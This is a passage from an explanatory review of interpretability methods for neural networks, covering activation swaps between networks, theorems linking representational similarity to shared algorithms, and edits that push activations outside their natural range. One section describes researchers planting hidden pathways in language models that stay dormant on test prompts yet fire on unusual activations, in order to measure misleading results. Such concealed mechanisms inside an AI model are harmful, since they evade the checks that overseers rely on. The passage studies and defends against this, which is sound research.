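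The negative result does not rule out a small advantage for a circuit's own band, because the test could reliably detect only advantages of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The study also could not detect specialization in individual features within a component, because its circuits consist of connections between whole components.

The way researchers test a circuit can also hide what it does. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, not just those the search selected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

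### Swaps between separate networks

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, extends DAS to separate networks. Each network gets its own learned rotation, Q, which is meant to separate the activity that affects its behaviour from the rest. To transfer activity from network A to network B, the method computes

new h_B = Q_B⁻¹ [ (I − D) Q_B h_B + D Q_A h_A ]

D selects the coordinates to swap and I − D keeps the others. The method rotates both sets of activations, replaces the selected coordinates of B with those of A, and rotates the result back. Network B then continues from the modified activations, and the swap succeeds if B behaves as A would have.

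Grant trains the rotations on swaps from A to B, from B to A and within each network, and reports the accuracy of the worst direction. The swaps within each network encourage the rotation to select activity that the network itself uses.

The main experiments used small networks trained to count. The network receives between 1 and 20 tokens and has to output the same number of response tokens. Swaps worked well between gated recurrent units (GRUs, networks that carry a hidden state from one step to the next) trained from different random starting weights. But these networks' input embeddings scored low on representational similarity analysis.

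Comparing a GRU with a transformer gave the opposite result. The similarity indices suggested that their hidden states were alike, but swapping those states between the networks gave low accuracy. A GRU relies on its hidden state to carry the count forward. Transformers trained on this task instead recompute the count from the whole sequence at every step, so changing one hidden state does not change the count they use later. The hidden states therefore carry similar information but have different roles.

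Grant also compared the method with stitching. Both DAS and Model Alignment Search needed about four coordinates to transfer the GRUs' behaviour, whereas a stitching map with two dimensions worked almost perfectly. Grant's explanation is that a stitching map can use activity that has no effect in the sender. The map also replaces the receiver's whole activation, so it only has to find one activation that works for each output.

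In other tests, GRUs learned to output the count rounded to a multiple of 3, or its remainder after division by 4. DAS found a number variable in each network, but these variables transferred less well between networks trained on different tasks. Grant also fine-tuned some copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to produce toxic text and others to produce non-toxic text. Swaps between two toxic models were more accurate than swaps between a toxic and a non-toxic one. Swaps between two non-toxic models did not differ significantly in accuracy from the mixed swaps, so the method separated the two groups in only one direction.

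Even this method can match networks that rely on different properties, such as the earlier networks that output x₁ and x₂. The rotations can align the coordinate that holds x₁ in the first network with the one that holds x₂ in the second. After a swap, each network outputs the number the other would have output, so accuracy is 100% in every direction. This correctly shows that both networks copy one number to the output, but not that they take it from different parts of the input. Testing each network separately against the algorithm "output x₁" would reveal the difference, because only the first would pass.

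Researchers comparing a network with a brain may have recordings from the brain but no way to insert activations into it. Grant imitated this situation with two GRUs by using only recordings from one of them during training. An extra training objective made the swapped activations resemble recorded ones that had led to the desired behaviour. This method transferred behaviour into the recorded network better than stitching did. Checking the result still required intervening on that network, which in a real brain would take some form of stimulation.

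### When similar representations imply the same algorithm

Similarity indices need no interventions, so it would be useful to know when they are enough. Sun and Toneva prove a theorem about this in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026). Toneva also led the work on the two-region test for brains.

They call a simplified description of a network's computation an interpretation, and any circuit that fits it an implementation. Two interpretations are close if every implementation of one is close to some implementation of the other. The distance between interpretations A₁ and A₂ then has an upper limit:

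d(A₁, A₂) ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + 2ω + d_repr + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ

The terms on the right have the following meanings:

- d_repr measures how badly a linear map predicts each network's activations from the other's.
- κ₁ and κ₂ are the largest distances between two implementations of the same interpretation. They are large if an interpretation is so vague that very different circuits fit it.
- δ₁ and δ₂ measure how far each network is from having layers that predict the output linearly and that the output predicts linearly in turn.
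- Δ limits how much the two networks' outputs differ on the task.
- ω measures how much of the relevant circuit activity is missing from the representations.

Similar representations therefore imply similar interpretations if the networks give nearly the same outputs, their layers are almost linearly related to those outputs, the representations capture the relevant activity, and the interpretations are specific. Suppose d_repr is 0.1, δ₁, δ₂ and Δ are each 0.05, and ω is 0.025. Together, these terms contribute 0.3 to the limit on how much the interpretations can differ. If κ₁ and κ₂ are each 0.1, the limit is 0.5. If they are each 5, the limit is 10.3, and we can infer almost nothing about the interpretations from the similarity of the representations.

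The theorem also needs an implementation of the second interpretation that fits the first network's architecture, and it assumes that a small change in a circuit can't cause an unlimited change in the representation. If L is the largest possible ratio between those two changes, there is also a lower limit:

d(A₁, A₂) ≥ (d_repr − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (L + 1)

With the same values for δ₁, δ₂ and Δ, a d_repr of 1 implies a distance of at least 0.425 if L is 1, but of at least only 0.025 if L is 33. So different representations are weak evidence of different interpretations when the representation is very sensitive to details of the circuit.

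The condition on δ is hard to meet because a layer often carries information that never reaches the output. In the network that outputs x₁, the output doesn't determine x₂, so δ is large. Δ is also large, because the other network outputs x₂. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that these two networks have the same interpretation, although their hidden layers are identical. If x₁ and x₂ are equal in every input of the task, neither δ nor Δ is large, and the networks can count as equivalent. The theorem compares them only on the task's inputs, so they could still differ on other inputs.

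Sun and Toneva also turned their idea into a practical test. They make variants of each network by changing parts outside the circuit for the task, then check whether a network is more similar to its own variants than to the other network. The score is 1 if similarity can't be used to distinguish a network's own variants from the other network, and 0 if it always can.

They tried this on transformers built with different algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted its elements. Pairs of networks with different sorting algorithms had an average score of 0.43, while pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01.

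In pretrained language models, the test had to distinguish GPT-2 from Pythia models, which earlier studies had found to use different circuits to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". The average score between the two families was 0.13, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them, but two Pythia models had unexpectedly high scores with GPT-2 models. The test also relies on knowing which parts lie outside the circuit, and researchers usually need interventions to find that out.

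### Several explanations can pass the same test

More than one algorithm can match the same network with perfect interchange accuracy. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that the researchers could list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The researchers tested two algorithms for XOR, and both matched the network with 100% accuracy. Each algorithm also matched several different groups of units.

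The same problem arises with a network that adds three numbers in one step. Suppose its hidden units hold a, b and c, and the output is their sum. One proposed algorithm first adds a and b, and another first adds b and c. With the base input (1, 2, 4) and the source input (5, 3, 1), setting the units for a and b to their source values gives 5 + 3 + 4 = 12, as the first algorithm predicts. Setting only the units for b and c to their source values gives 1 + 3 + 1 = 5, as the second predicts. Both algorithms pass this test for every pair of inputs, although the network never computes either intermediate sum.

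Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may accept any explanation that works. But matching the same algorithm doesn't show that two networks compute the answer in the same way, since each may also match a different algorithm.

The problem gets worse when the map between network and algorithm is flexible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak conditions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm. One condition is that different inputs produce different activations, so no information is lost. The map can then do the computation itself, as some trained maps did in model stitching.

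Sutter and colleagues confirmed this in language models with random weights, where non-linear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on a sentence-completion task like the one above. They also found matches in small trained models that could not do the task. Restricting the map to linear functions avoids such matches, but it can miss information stored non-linearly. The maps needed for a perfect match did, however, become simpler as training progressed. An untrained network is therefore a useful control, as in stitching, provided that the maps for both networks are equally flexible.

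### Edits that leave the natural range

An edit can also produce activations that the network never has on real inputs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that this can happen even if every copied value comes from a real input. Suppose a network's activations for one category always lie on or inside a circle of radius 1 centred at (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the circle. Copying the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle.

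The researchers found such shifts with several common methods, including a version of DAS. A shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if it activates a pathway that real inputs never use and that happens to produce the expected answer.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured this risk by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could respond to unusual activations. Liu and Chen switched them off to determine exactly which edits depended on them. They trained DAS on these models in a task that required choosing between "he" and "she". When the pathways pushed individual units outside their normal range, they supplied more than half of the effect in 81–100% of successful swaps.

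In the pronoun task, two common measures of how far an edited activation lies from natural ones were worse than chance at identifying misleading successes, which tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Restricting later units to their range on real inputs and checking whether the effect disappeared worked better, but this test was unreliable when every unit stayed within its usual range and only the combination was unusual.

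These rates come from models that Liu and Chen had altered. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on later units leaving their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% in one test of subject–verb agreement, where Liu and Chen had barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. The share of ordinary swaps that mislead therefore seems to depend on both the model and the search.

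A control edit can help test whether an edit changes a model's output merely by disrupting it. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that edited activations in Gemma 3 kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals. This alone is weak evidence against disruption, because natural activations mostly had similarities of at least 0.997 with each other. Edits at the next token position provide stronger evidence, because they shifted the activations by a similar amount but had a very different effect on the model's stated confidence. General disruption would not explain that difference, although a hidden pathway at one position still could.

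### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should say exactly which quantity a claim is about, which interventions would measure it and which other explanations the evidence leaves open. They sort claims by Pearl's three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. For example, if a probe on one layer can predict whether a model will refuse a request, that is evidence that refusal can be read from the layer, but not that the layer computes it. If editing the layer changes how often the model refuses, the layer affects refusal on the tested prompts, but it may not be the only mechanism or work the same way on new prompts.

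By this standard, the title *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* is too strong for the study's evidence. Bayat Makou and colleagues are more careful in their abstract, where they report no reliable evidence that the frequency bands involve different computations.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. The count depends on how one interprets ordinary verbs such as "encodes", which they treat as a possible counterfactual claim, though they acknowledge that authors may use it only by convention.

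They also describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This is too pessimistic for claims about particular activations, which a researcher can test by rerunning a network on the same prompt with one activation changed. It is more convincing for claims about concepts. To find out what a model would have done if it had represented a request as harmless, the researcher must know which activations represent harmlessness and change only those.

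The main opposing view comes from Neel Nanda and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that interpretability research should be judged by its success at well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that such success will carry over to new situations only if the tasks rule out explanations that would fail there. They point to probes built on sparse autoencoder features, which stopped working well when the data changed.

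The practical approach makes sense if researchers want to detect or control a behaviour and can test the method under realistic conditions. It is less suited to deciding whether two networks process a stimulus in the same way, because the method can work equally well on both for different reasons.
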